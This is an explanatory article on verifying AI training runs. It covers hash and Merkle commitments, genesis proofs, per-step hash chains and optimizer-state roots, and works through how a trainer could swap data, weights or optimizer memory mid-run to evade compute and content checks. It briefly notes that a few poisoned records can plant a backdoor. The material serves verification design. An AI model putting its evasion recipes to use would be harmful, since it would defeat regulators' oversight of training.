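# Do published commitments to training data and initial weights protect against a swap during the run?

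## Commitments, training steps and the two kinds of swap

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many thousands of small steps, each using a small part of a large dataset. Before the first step, the developer can publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset and of the starting weights. Anyone who later receives a copy of either can check it against the fingerprint, so the developer cannot pass off a different dataset as the original. But the fingerprint is no evidence of which data and weights the run used, because it stays the same if the developer feeds in other data or loads other weights during training. To show what went into the model, the developer needs to allow further checks, during the run or on its records.

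The trainer runs the training and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims. The verifier may be a regulator, a foreign government or the reader of a scientific paper. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumed a trainer who gains from breaking a rule but will break it only while still appearing to comply. A swap in the middle of a run is attractive to such a trainer.

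### Hashes, binding and Merkle roots

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces a 32-byte (256-bit) hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash, or to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one for a 256-bit hash by trial and error would take on the order of 2^128 attempts.

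A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. Suppose the trainer publishes the hash of a dataset on Monday and shows the verifier a dataset on Friday. The verifier hashes Friday's dataset and compares the result with the published hash. If the datasets differ but the hashes match, the trainer has found a collision. A commitment is binding if nobody can do this in practice. That is an assumption, and such assumptions sometimes fail. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. Someone who can guess the data can also confirm the guess by hashing it, so a trainer who wants to prevent this mixes a secret random number into the input.

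With one hash over a whole dataset, a verifier needs the whole dataset to check a single record. A Merkle tree removes this requirement. For example, a dataset might contain four training records: a recipe (d0), a news report (d1), a poem (d2) and a page of code (d3). The rule below comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates that anyone can audit. H is the hash function and || joins strings end to end.

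- L0 = H(00 || d0), and in the same way L1, L2 and L3
- A = H(01 || L0 || L1)
- B = H(01 || L2 || L3)
- root = H(01 || A || B)

The prefixes 00 and 01 distinguish records from inner nodes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. The trainer publishes only the root. To show later that the poem is in the list, the trainer hands over the poem and a membership proof, which consists of the hashes L3 and A. The verifier computes L2 from the poem, B from L2 and L3, and the root from A and B, then checks the result against the published root. The recipe, the news report and the code stay private. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a list of a million records needs about 20 hashes, and one for a billion needs about 30.

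Suppose the trainer now tries the same thing with a different poem. L2 changes, and the trainer can choose any values for L3 and A. If the verifier still computes the published root, then two different inputs have produced the same hash at some step on the way up to the root. That is a collision, so the root is as binding as the hash function used to build it.

A membership proof can also show a record's position in the list, because hashes are joined in a fixed left-right order. Position matters because a training schedule picks records by number. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by recomputing parts of it, writes each record's number into its leaf. The proof cannot show which records the model was trained on, because the tree stays the same if training skips a record in it or uses one from outside.

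The choice of hash function mostly affects how much computation is needed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists bit-oriented functions such as BLAKE3 and functions such as Poseidon2, whose arithmetic suits the cryptographic proofs that some verification systems build on top of the tree.

### One training step, and a chain of them

The smallest possible model has a single weight w and predicts y = w × x. Suppose w is 2 and the batch, the set of records for this step, holds one record, with x = 3 and a correct answer of 9.

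In the forward pass, the model multiplies its weight by the input to get a prediction, 2 × 3 = 6. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target, ½ × (6 − 9)² = 4.5. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. The optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small factor called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9. The next step starts from 2.9 and uses the next batch. Training a large language model follows the same sequence, with hundreds of billions of weights and many records at a time.

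Most optimizers used in practice also have a memory. Adam, a standard choice, keeps running averages of earlier gradients and uses them to scale each update, so two runs with the same weights and the same batch can still update differently. Shavit therefore proposes that trainers save the optimizer's memory along with the weights. Training also uses random numbers to shuffle the data and to apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The training state is everything the next step depends on: weights, optimizer memory, random-number state and position in the data.

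In *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs in research, Liu and Sharma (2026) write a training step as a function f(θ, s, d) = (θ′, s′). It takes the current weights θ, the optimizer memory s and the batch d, and returns the new weights and memory. Each change from one training state to the next is a transition, which is false if the declared procedure and data would not have produced it. A run of 100,000 steps is a chain of 100,000 transitions, each starting from the state the previous one produced. If all of them are true, the initial state and the declared procedure and data determine the final model. If one is false, the final model is generally different, even when the other 99,999 are true. A fingerprint of the data and initial weights, taken at the start, therefore gives a verifier little information about the final model.

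An honest repetition of a training step may differ slightly from the original. Graphics processors (GPUs) round as they add long lists of numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order can vary between runs. The verifier must therefore either require the trainer to fix the order of operations or allow a tolerance, which also gives a dishonest trainer some room to make small changes undetected.

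### The initial commitment

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) presents the fullest published design for checking such a chain at the scale of leading models. Peigné-Lefebvre works at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, and Nguyen and Wang work at Sorbonne University. Their design is meant to let a regulator or treaty partner check claims about a training run without seeing the data, weights or architecture. It relies mainly on zero-knowledge proofs, which show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It covers pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every input.

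Before training, the trainer publishes one value:

h = H( H(specification) || MerkleRoot(dataset) || MerkleRoot(W0) )

W0 is the initial weights. The specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's layers, the optimizer, the numerical precision, the batch size and the seeds for shuffling and dropout. It stays private, and only its hash goes into the formula. The specification and the dataset together determine which records go into each batch, so the initial commitment fixes the order in which the data is used as well as the data itself.

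The outer hash covers all three parts, so the trainer cannot later pair the dataset of one run with the starting weights of another. To check a single record, the verifier follows its membership proof up to the dataset root, adds the other two parts and recomputes h. The paper's appendices put the two roots in the opposite order, which also works as long as both parties use the same order. With SHA-256, h takes up only 32 bytes, while a copy of the weights for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes.

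The idea of committing first is older than this design. Shavit suggested in 2023 that trainers commit to their settings and batches at the start, because nobody yet knows which weights the run will reach and so a trainer cannot tailor a false history to fit the result. Shavit also noted that this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where a model may learn from its own output, which does not exist at the start. *OVIG* begins with published roots of the initial model and the dataset, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a scheme for proving the later adaptation of a language model, begins in much the same way. Each of these schemes requires more than the initial commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that without a proof tying it to the hardware, their own initial commitment is "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

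Their blueprint is a design with estimates, and nobody has deployed it. The authors expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and estimate that the protocol would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the trainer's budget. The largest part of that cost comes from making GPUs repeat their arithmetic exactly. They measured it at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, and extrapolated the figure for a model almost sixty times that size. They also list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody had demonstrated one when they wrote, and a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol. On the Manifund funding page *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), Wang leaves experiments and prototypes to an implementation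 team and says the project is most likely to fail because the robust protocols turn out too expensive or the affordable ones turn out vulnerable.

### Data swaps and weight swaps

A data swap is training on one or more batches that the committed dataset and schedule do not prescribe. For example, a trainer that committed to a dataset of licensed books might, at step 40,000, train on a batch of questions from the test it will later use to report the model's score. Using committed records at the wrong step is also a data swap, as when the trainer repeats favored documents far more often than the schedule allows.

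In a weight swap, the trainer replaces the model's weights partway through the run with weights that the previous step did not produce. For example, the trainer might pause after step 40,000, load the weights of a second model it has trained elsewhere on undeclared data, and continue with the prescribed batches.

In the one-weight model, the first step should use the record x = 3 with answer 9 and produce a new weight of 2.9. In a data swap, the trainer uses x = 1 with answer 5 instead, so the prediction is 2, the gradient is −3 and the new weight is 2.3. The arithmetic is correct, but the record is wrong. In a weight swap, the trainer uses the right record, gets 2.9, and then starts the second step from 4. Each step is correct on its own, but the second doesn't start from the weight the first produced. A verifier who recomputes a step's arithmetic from whatever batch the trainer supplies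 will therefore miss the data swap, and one who only checks batches against the dataset root will miss the weight swap.

A trainer could also leave the weights alone and replace the optimizer's running averages, so that the next update changes the weights incorrectly even on a legitimate batch. Liu and Sharma treat a replaced optimizer state as one way to sneak in an invalid update, which is a good reason to commit to the whole training state and not just the weights.

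### What is at stake for a verifier

Some verifiers care about where the training data came from. Liu and Sharma are concerned with science, where a paper's readers cannot easily tell whether a model did well because of a better training method or because it had seen the test questions, and repeating the run to find out is too expensive. In one of Shavit's examples, a government might want to know whether a training set contains code for exploiting security holes. Shavit points out that training for harmful and for beneficial purposes requires the same hardware and differs at most in code and data, so inspecting the data center will not show which kind of training took place.

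Others care about the amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10^26 until its revocation in 2025. Both relied on the trainer's own reporting, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note. Replacing one batch with another of the same size leaves the count unchanged, but a weight swap can make the count far too low, because it omits the computation that produced the new weights. Suppose a trainer declares a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, and early on loads weights from an undeclared run that used 7 × 10^24. The finished model took close to 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, but an accurate count of the declared run includes little more than half of them.

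Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's work into confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the developer says they are and confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. Finding a swap is part of the first task, while finding the hidden run that produced the swapped-in weights is part of the second. That run may have taken place in a data center the verifier does not know about, but the swap brings its weights into a run the verifier can inspect.

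## What the commitment made before training leaves unproved

Suppose two trainers have the same specification, dataset and initial weights, and each plans a run of 1,000 steps. Before step 1, both publish the same 32-byte commitment, because the hash depends only on those three inputs. Trainer A then follows the schedule to the end. Trainer B follows it for 499 steps, trains on a batch of undeclared test questions at step 500, and then returns to the schedule. Trainer B may not have decided to cheat until after publishing the commitment.

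A verifier can't detect the swap by asking for more detail about the commitment. It can ask for the record at position 7,312 with its membership proof, or for one layer of the initial weights, but the honest trainer and the one who makes the swap will give the same correct answer. Any test that uses only the commitment and the data behind it therefore gives the same result for both runs.

The two final models differ, but a verifier holding trainer B's model would have to repeat the run to learn what honest training would have produced. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, rule this out as a routine method, because a government that checked every developer this way would need to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

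### Naming, holding and using a dataset

A trainer who publishes a dataset's fingerprint could be claiming "this is the dataset I named", "I hold this dataset" or "this run used this dataset".

The fingerprint supports the claim about naming, since the verifier can check any record against it.

The commitment is weak evidence that the trainer holds the data. A Merkle root is a short string that anyone can copy, so a trainer could publish the root of a well-known public dataset without downloading it. A trainer could also delete its own dataset after publishing the root. The verifier can test possession by asking for records at random. If 5 percent of the records are missing, a request for 128 random records will hit at least one gap with probability 1 − 0.95^128, or about 99.9 percent. Correct answers show only that the trainer can get the data at the time of the request.

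Holding every record in the declared dataset does not prove that a trainer used them, because the trainer could keep that dataset on one disk and train from another. Evidence of use has to come from something the run computed from the data, such as gradients or updated weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) likewise note that a valid hash in the records of *REPLAYAUDIT*, their system for auditing fine-tuning by rerunning selected steps, does not certify that the computation took place.

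### What the combined hash adds

Suppose a trainer plans two runs. One trains fresh random weights on licensed books, and the other trains an older model's weights on scraped web pages. If the trainer publishes a separate hash for each dataset and each set of initial weights, it can later claim to have trained the older model on the licensed books, even though that run never took place. If it instead publishes one combined hash for each run, only the two planned pairings will match a published hash, unless the trainer finds a collision.

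The specification belongs in the combination for the same reason. In the system built by Xia and colleagues, the first training record ties together the specification, the dataset root, the complete initial state and the weights of the base model. They removed some of these links to test the effect. Without the specification's fingerprint, a trainer could substitute a different base model without the audit detecting it.

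Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow a fourth part of the commitment, a list of limits that the trainer promises to respect, such as a maximum number of steps or arithmetic operations. Publishing the limits in the initial commitment prevents the trainer from raising one after the run has exceeded it. The commitment does not show whether the run stayed within the limits, so their design leaves that to proofs made during training.

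A trainer could also publish ten initial commitments and later point to whichever suits the model it ended up with. Each commitment is binding, but the hash function doesn't prevent the trainer from choosing among them. The verifier needs a rule that every run has exactly one commitment, registered before the run begins.

None of this distinguishes trainer A from trainer B, because both publish the same combined hash. A trainer can commit to a consistent set of training data and initial weights and then use different ones in the run.

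### The genesis proof

The blueprint by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues takes a first step from naming the ingredients to using them. Before the main run, the trainer carries out one training step under conditions that the verifier partly controls, and proves that it did so correctly. They call this the genesis proof. It works as follows:

1. The trainer publishes the initial commitment.
2. The verifier chooses random positions in the committed dataset and sends them to the trainer.
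3. The trainer collects the records at those positions and puts them into a batch in the prescribed order.
4. Starting from the initial weights W0, the trainer runs one full training step on the batch. The result is a new set of weights, W1.
5. The trainer produces a zero-knowledge proof that each record sits at the requested position in the dataset, that the step followed the specification and that it produced W1. W1 becomes the first link in the chain of hashes that the trainer publishes during the run.

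The verifier chooses the positions after publication, so the trainer cannot prepare a convincing result in advance for a batch it picked itself. The membership proofs stop the trainer from replacing awkward records with others. The step runs the whole training pipeline, including the backward pass and the optimizer, so the proof should fail if the code that ran differs from the specification.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the authors estimate that proving a full genesis step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving a batch of 128 records would exercise the same code for about $1,000. These estimates depend on a proving speed that the authors say may be optimistic. The genesis proof must also cover a backward pass, which nobody had yet proved for a full language model.

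If it works, the genesis proof shows that the trainer committed to real data and weights and could run the declared procedure on them. Without the proof, a trainer could publish a hash and never run anything, so the authors call the commitment alone a declaration of intent.

But the proof covers a single step, which trainers A and B can both complete honestly. If the verifier sends them the same positions, they compute the same W1, and trainer B still has 499 steps to go before it cheats. A proof finished at the start of the run cannot contain information about a batch the trainer chooses later. A trainer can also run the declared program for the genesis step and a different program afterward.

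The paper is inconsistent about how the genesis step fits into the run. Its description of the protocol makes W1 the first link in the run's hash chain, but its formal definition lists the genesis step separately from steps 1 to T, whose batches come from the committed schedule. A batch the verifier picks at random will almost never match the one scheduled for step 1, so the two versions generally lead to different weights. Under the first version, the run begins with a step outside its own schedule. Under the second, the genesis step is a trial that isn't part of the run, and even step 1 of the run needs its own check. Implementers would have to choose between the versions, since the next link in the chain depends on which W1 the trainer continues from.

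The same limit applies when the genesis proof is used, as the paper proposes, to catch a trainer who declares a small model and trains a larger one. According to the paper, a model with wider layers has weight tables of a different shape, so its weights sit at different places in the Merkle tree, and opening a single weight would expose the mismatch. That works if the trainer committed to the larger model's weights. But a more careful trainer could commit to a small model of the declared size, pass the genesis proof with it, and then train the larger one. Only checks on later steps, or on the machines, would reveal the switch.

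### Where the initial weights came from

The genesis proof covers what the trainer does with W0 but not how the trainer obtained W0. Those weights could already have been trained for months on undeclared data. The trainer could then commit to them, pass the genesis proof and follow the declared procedure at every step without swapping any weights, and the undeclared data would still have shaped the model.

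If the committed initial weights come from earlier training, the declared run omits the operations that produced them, as it does with a weight swap. But a verifier who checked every step of the declared run would find nothing wrong.

In the extreme case Choi and colleagues describe, a trainer who needs a false history for a finished model simply declares that the initial weights were the final weights. A less obvious trick is to choose initial weights that look random but lie close to the final ones. Fresh weights are normally small random numbers, so the verifier could test whether W0 has the right statistical distribution. Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose, citing earlier attacks that exploited the choice of initial weights. A distribution describes how often each value occurs, so a trainer with billions of weights still has a great deal of freedom over where to put each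 value.

Their solution is to take the choice away from the trainer. The trainer hashes each of the records d1 to dn, joins the hashes, adds a number r of its own choosing and hashes the result:

s = H( H(d1) || H(d2) || ... || H(dn) || r )

The result s is a seed. A public pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long random-looking sequence, turns s into the initial weights, and a second generator turns s into the order of the data. A verifier who has the record hashes and r can recompute s, generate the weights and compare them with W0. If W0 came from an already trained model, the two will not match.

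The number r lets a trainer repeat an experiment from a different starting point. It has 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion possible starting points for each dataset. The trainer can try as many as its resources allow, but it can steer the result only by guessing.

This construction also forces the trainer to fix the dataset before it knows the initial weights. Someone who knows a model's current weights can design records that push them in a chosen direction. But here, changing one bit of one record produces a new seed, new initial weights and a new data order, so adding records designed for one set of initial weights replaces those weights.

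The argument relies on an idealized hash function, and the authors present their methods as heuristics, not a proven protocol. They suggest that it may be infeasible to find a seed from which honest training leads to a chosen final model, but they do not prove it. The method also requires a dataset that exists before training, so it cannot be used for reinforcement learning.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not yet require anything comparable. Their main security result takes W0 as given. They list proof of its origin as a future upgrade, V8, which they say still lacks several specifications, including how to draw the random numbers, how to round them to the model's number format and in what order to store them. These details matter because a difference of one bit in one weight changes the Merkle root, and the verifier would then reject an honest trainer.

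Publishing a seed is not enough on its own, because different chips turn the same seed into different numbers. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own random number generator. Even on one GPU, the numbers can depend on how the chip divides the work among its thousands of parallel lanes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, faced this problem when they built a language model whose training steps anyone can replay. They used a counter-based generator, which computes the random number for position i directly from the seed and i, so a given weight gets the same number on every machine, however the work is divided.

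OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion weights. The released run uses the seed 42 and draws its initial weights from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, cut off at two standard deviations. With the published code, a verifier can generate the same weights and compare them bit for bit, so the technical obstacle to checking fresh weights can be overcome, at least for a model of this size. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the seed from the dataset. OPEN-1B's seed does not depend on the dataset, so the developers could have known the initial weights when they chose the data. That is less of a concern here because they released the entire dataset. A trainer who keeps its data secret would have more reason to derive the seed from the data.

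A seed cannot account for initial weights that are supposed to come from earlier training. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, as does reinforcement learning on top of a language model. The verifier then needs a record of the earlier run that ends in the weights the new run starts from. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying the starting model through the hash chain of its pre-training run. Without such a record, the new commitment identifies the starting model but gives no evidence of what data and training produced it.

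### Harmful data in the committed dataset

A trainer can also include the harmful data from the start, which makes a swap unnecessary. The commitment fixes which records are in the dataset, and it is just as valid for a dataset of instructions for making weapons as for one of licensed books. If the schedule prescribes a harmful record at step 500, training on it at that step matches what the trainer declared.

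Xia and colleagues simulated 200-step training runs in which the auditor checks 10 steps at random. When the trainer used data from outside the committed dataset in 1, 5 or 10 steps, the expected detection rates were 5.0, 22.8 and 40.9 percent, and the simulated rates were within two percentage points of them. As a negative control, a test in which the audit should find nothing, they also simulated runs in which poisoned records were part of the committed dataset. The detection rate was zero, no matter how many steps used those records.

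That figure is zero because the simulator counts a step as false only if it departs from what the trainer committed to, and the paper's threat model excludes harmful committed data. Neither checking more steps nor cryptographically proving every step would raise the figure.

Finding harmful content requires examining the records, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to do this without revealing them. Before training, the trainer promises that a public classifier, which labels records as acceptable or not, will flag no more than a certain share of the dataset. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the result of running the classifier on a random sample of committed records.

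The authors use Hoeffding's inequality to generalize from the sample to the whole dataset. For n sampled records, the probability that the flagged share in the sample falls short of the true share by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 records and an ε of 3 percentage points, this probability is less than one in 60 million. So if the classifier flags 1 percent of the sample, the verifier can be very confident that the classifier would flag no more than 4 percent of the dataset.

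Running a classifier on a random sample of records works for checking a rule about the general makeup of a dataset, but it is poor at finding a few dangerous records. If 1,000 records in a billion are harmful, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including one. Yet Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of records can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. A larger sample does not help if the classifier labels the harmful records acceptable.

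Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this kind of evasion semantic smuggling and expect it to require much denser checking than their main use, enforcing limits on computation. They estimate that checking a computation limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a large run. They expect claims about content to need closer to 500 checks, which would cost about $7 million if each covered a full training step.

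The commitment is more useful to a verifier who has permission to read the dataset, because the trainer cannot remove a harmful record without changing the public root. If the trainer has to keep the data, investigators can search it years later, after the model has misbehaved and they know what to look for. A trainer who expects such a search has a reason to leave harmful records out of the committed dataset and add them at step 500.

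## Publishing a root after every step

To get evidence about later steps, the verifier can require the trainer to keep publishing during the run. After each step, the trainer hashes the numbers the step used and produced, and publishes the hashes before it learns which steps the verifier will check.

### What the trainer hashes

A step root is the Merkle root of one tensor (an array of numbers, such as a table of weights or a batch of inputs) from one step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their step roots for transformers, the architecture behind almost all large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives a tensor with one row per token (a word or part of a word) and computes three more from it, called queries, keys and values. Attention then compares the queries with the keys to determine how much of each token's values to pass on to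 other tokens. The trainer hashes six tensors in every layer: the layer's input, queries, keys, values, attention output and final output.

The trainer does not hash the layer's other intermediate results at first. Attention's comparison scores never reach the GPU's main memory, so the trainer has no stored copy to hash. It can recompute most of the others and hash them later if the verifier asks about the step.

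All six tensors come from the forward pass, but verifying training also requires checking how the weights changed. The paper's worked example therefore adds roots for the gradients and the new weights, and its formal definition also includes the optimizer's state. An implementer should follow the formal definition, because a trainer can hide a swap in anything the roots don't cover.

### The hash chain

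The trainer joins all the roots from step t into one value, C(t), and links these values into a chain:

- a(0) = H("ANCHOR/INIT" || h)
- a(t) = H("ANCHOR/LINK" || a(t−1) || C(t) || n(t) || t)

Here h is the initial commitment and n(t) is a fingerprint of the network traffic between the machines during step t. The text labels stop anyone from passing off the first link as a later one. Every link includes the one before it, so the last link of a 1,000-step run depends on all 1,000 values of C(t) and on their order.

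The verifier signs the final link after the last step, and only then reveals the audit seed, the random number that decides which steps it will check. The verifier published a commitment to the seed before training, so it can't change the selection after seeing the records.

This order of events matters for trainer B, which trained on undeclared test questions at step 500. If trainer B could still edit its records after learning that the verifier will check step 500 but not step 501, it could rerun step 500 with the scheduled batch and record the correct result. The record of step 501 would then start from those correct weights and end at the weights the real run had reached, which would move the false transition to a step that nobody checks. With the signed chain, changing C(500) changes link 500 and every later link, so the new record no longer leads to the link the verifier signed.

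The chain only helps if someone other than the trainer holds a later link. Recomputing 1,000 short hashes takes a fraction of a second, so a trainer who keeps the whole chain private can rewrite it at any time. Liu and Sharma sign each record with a key that is used only once. A program on the trainer's machine derives the next key from the current one, then deletes the old key. This protects old records as long as the trainer can't extract keys from the program or alter it, as Liu and Sharma assume.

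The systems differ in how often the trainer publishes. In *OVIG*, the trainer posts its roots once, after training. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning results in science, puts one root on a public ledger after each epoch, which is one pass through the dataset. Either schedule prevents trainer B's edit if the steps to check are selected after publication. But a trainer who publishes only at the end knows the final model when writing the record, and can use that knowledge to choose which step will contain the false transition. Publishing after every step removes that advantage, but makes little difference to a trainer who planned the swap in advance.

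A frozen chain also doesn't guarantee that the trainer still has the tensors it was computed from. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. To check older steps, the trainer can save occasional complete states and recompute the steps between them. Alternatively, the verifier can divide the run into windows, then freeze and check each one before the trainer deletes its data. If the trainer can't produce a tensor that the verifier selects, the verifier must count the check as failed rather than pick another step, because a trainer could otherwise hide a swap by losing the tensors that would reveal it.

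### A record can be permanent and false

In the one-weight model, the first step turns a weight of 2 into 2.9. A trainer who wants a weight of 4 can hash 4 instead and publish the result as the root of the new weight. This hash is as valid in the chain as the hash of 2.9, because the formula doesn't include the training calculation. So a published root of W(t+1) fixes the new weights but doesn't show that training produced them from W(t).

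*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning that a customer has paid a cloud provider to do. The system checks two properties separately. It first compares hashes to check that the stored tensors are the ones the provider committed to. It then recomputes part of the training to check that the provider did the arithmetic correctly. The hash check must pass first, because recomputing from altered inputs would prove nothing about the original run.

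*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying the owners of training data, provides only the first property. Each entry in its training ledger contains the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's test results and a commitment to the new weights. A hash chain joins the entries. The paper says that the ledger doesn't prove that any gradient step was computed correctly. A trainer could list the prescribed documents, train on others and still produce a valid ledger.

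### Matching the weights between steps

Large models don't fit on one machine, so each machine holds part of the weights and computes a root for its part. The trainer joins these roots in a fixed order into the combined weight root, which covers the whole model after an update. If one machine loads different weights, its root changes and so does the combined root. A model assembled from parts of different steps also won't match the published root.

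A step's record can contain two combined weight roots, one for the weights entering the step and one for the weights leaving it. Xia and colleagues include both in every record. Liu and Sharma do the same, but use compressed commitments instead of full roots. The verifier then checks that the weights leaving each step are the weights entering the next. A run of 100,000 steps requires 99,999 comparisons of 32-byte values, or about 6.4 megabytes of data. An ordinary laptop can do this in moments, so there is no reason to check only a sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues get the same result by publishing a single root between two steps, which serves as the output of one and the input of the other.

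The verifier must also check that the first step starts from the weights in the initial commitment and that the final model matches the last root.

Suppose the second batch in the one-weight model is x = 1 with a correct answer of 5. Starting from 2.9, an honest second step gives 3.11. A trainer who loads 4 between the steps gets 4.1 and wants to continue from there. It has to record something for the weight leaving step 1, the weight entering step 2 and the weight leaving step 2:

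| Leaving step 1 | Entering step 2 | Leaving step 2 | What is wrong with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 4 | 4.1 | The weights between the steps don't match |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 | Step 1 is false, since 2 should become 2.9 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | Step 2 is false, since 2.9 should become 3.11 |

The verifier catches the first version without recomputing anything. In the other two, the trainer passes the matching check by moving the swap inside a step, where it appears as a false transition. The trainer could also record 3.11 and delay the false transition, but a record that ends at the swapped model must contain one somewhere. The only other option is to record an honest run from start to finish and release a different model. The verifier can detect this only by checking the released model against the record.

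Matching therefore ensures that a verifier who recomputes the right step will detect a weight swap, but there may be only one such step. Xia and colleagues point out that later steps can be computed correctly from an altered state, so a verifier who recomputes any of them in isolation will find nothing wrong.

The matching check can catch a swap only if the swap changes the commitments. A full hash binds the trainer to every weight. Liu and Sharma use a commitment called a sketch, which takes less computation. They multiply each table of weights by a fixed random matrix, which reduces each row to a smaller set of numbers, and hash only those. If a row of 1,000 weights becomes 10 numbers, a change that leaves all 10 the same must alter at least 11 of the weights. The trainer can see the matrix, though, and could use it to find a change to more weights that the sketch misses. Liu and Sharma's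 proof therefore also assumes that a trusted program passes the same block of memory from each step to the next. A system that relies on hashes alone would need to hash all the weights.

### Why the optimizer's memory needs a root

Suppose the one-weight model uses momentum instead of the memoryless optimizer in the example so far. At each step, the optimizer multiplies its memory by 0.9, adds the new gradient, and then subtracts 0.1 times the result from the weight. The memory starts at 0. After the first step it is −9, and the weight is 2.9 as before. In the second step the gradient is −2.1, so the memory becomes 0.9 × (−9) − 2.1 = −10.2 and the weight becomes 3.92.

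A trainer could replace the −9 in the optimizer's memory with −100 between the steps. The memory then becomes −92.1 in the second step, and the weight jumps to 12.11. If the records cover only the weights, they don't show the swap, because the weight is 2.9 both at the end of step 1 and at the start of step 2. A verifier who recomputes step 1 gets 2.9, as recorded. To recompute step 2, the verifier must ask the trainer for the optimizer's memory. The trainer supplies −100, and the verifier gets 12.11, which also matches the record, so both steps pass.

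The trainer could solve the same equation backward to find a memory that produces any weight it wants. For each weight, Adam divides one of its two running averages by the square root of the other, so a trainer who can choose both has much the same freedom. Unless the trainer also commits to the memory, it could swap all the weights through the optimizer without leaving a false transition in the weights.

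Liu and Sharma's proof covers this by considering everything that can be wrong with a step's output. A step produces new weights and new memory, so a false transition must fall into one of three cases:

- The weights are wrong and the memory is right. This is the ordinary weight swap. When the verifier's program recomputes the step, it compares the sketch of the weights and also one weight chosen at random.
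- The weights are right and the memory is wrong. Comparing weights finds nothing, so the program compares the whole memory with the recomputed version.
- Both are wrong, and either comparison can expose the step.

In the momentum example, the trainer now has to commit to the memory leaving step 1. If it commits to −9, the value doesn't match the −100 entering step 2. If it commits to −100, step 1 is a false transition, because the correct memory is −9. Liu and Sharma compare the memory between steps with a purpose-built hash that mixes in secret random numbers. Each round has at most a one-half chance of missing a difference, so the chance that 20 rounds would all miss it is less than one in a million.

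Xia and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They altered Adam's running averages in a copy of an honest run and rebuilt the hashes so the record was consistent again. Their verifier rejected the altered record after comparing the recomputed state with the recorded one. Their records also cover the rest of the training state, including the position in the learning-rate schedule.

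It is easy to overlook that the commitment at each step must cover the optimizer's memory as well as the weights if the optimizer has memory, as Adam does. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their main text that the new weight root follows from the old weight root and the gradient root. That is true of optimizers without memory but not of Adam, which their design is meant to cover. Their formal definition fixes this by including the optimizer's memory in C(t), although its equation for a training step still lists only the batch and the weights as inputs. *SciCheck* divides a run into segments and records the optimizer's memory at the start of each one, but only the weights at the end. A verifier who recomputes a segment should therefore also compare the resulting memory with the memory recorded at the start of the next one.

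### What the hashing costs

In Llama 3.1 405B, the layer input, queries, attention output and layer output for a 2,048-token slice of the batch each take up about 67 megabytes, and the keys and values take up about 4 megabytes each. That makes about 275 megabytes per layer, or 35 gigabytes for all 126 layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that an H100, a data-center GPU, can hash 80 to 120 gigabytes a second. Hashing the six tensors across all layers would then take 300 to 450 milliseconds of a step that lasts about a second. Because most of this work would run alongside the training computation, they estimate it would lengthen training by 0.5 to 1.5 percent, or $0.5 million to $1.5 million on a $100 million run. These estimates assume an optimized program. For a simpler version, they estimate 1.6 to 3.3 percent.

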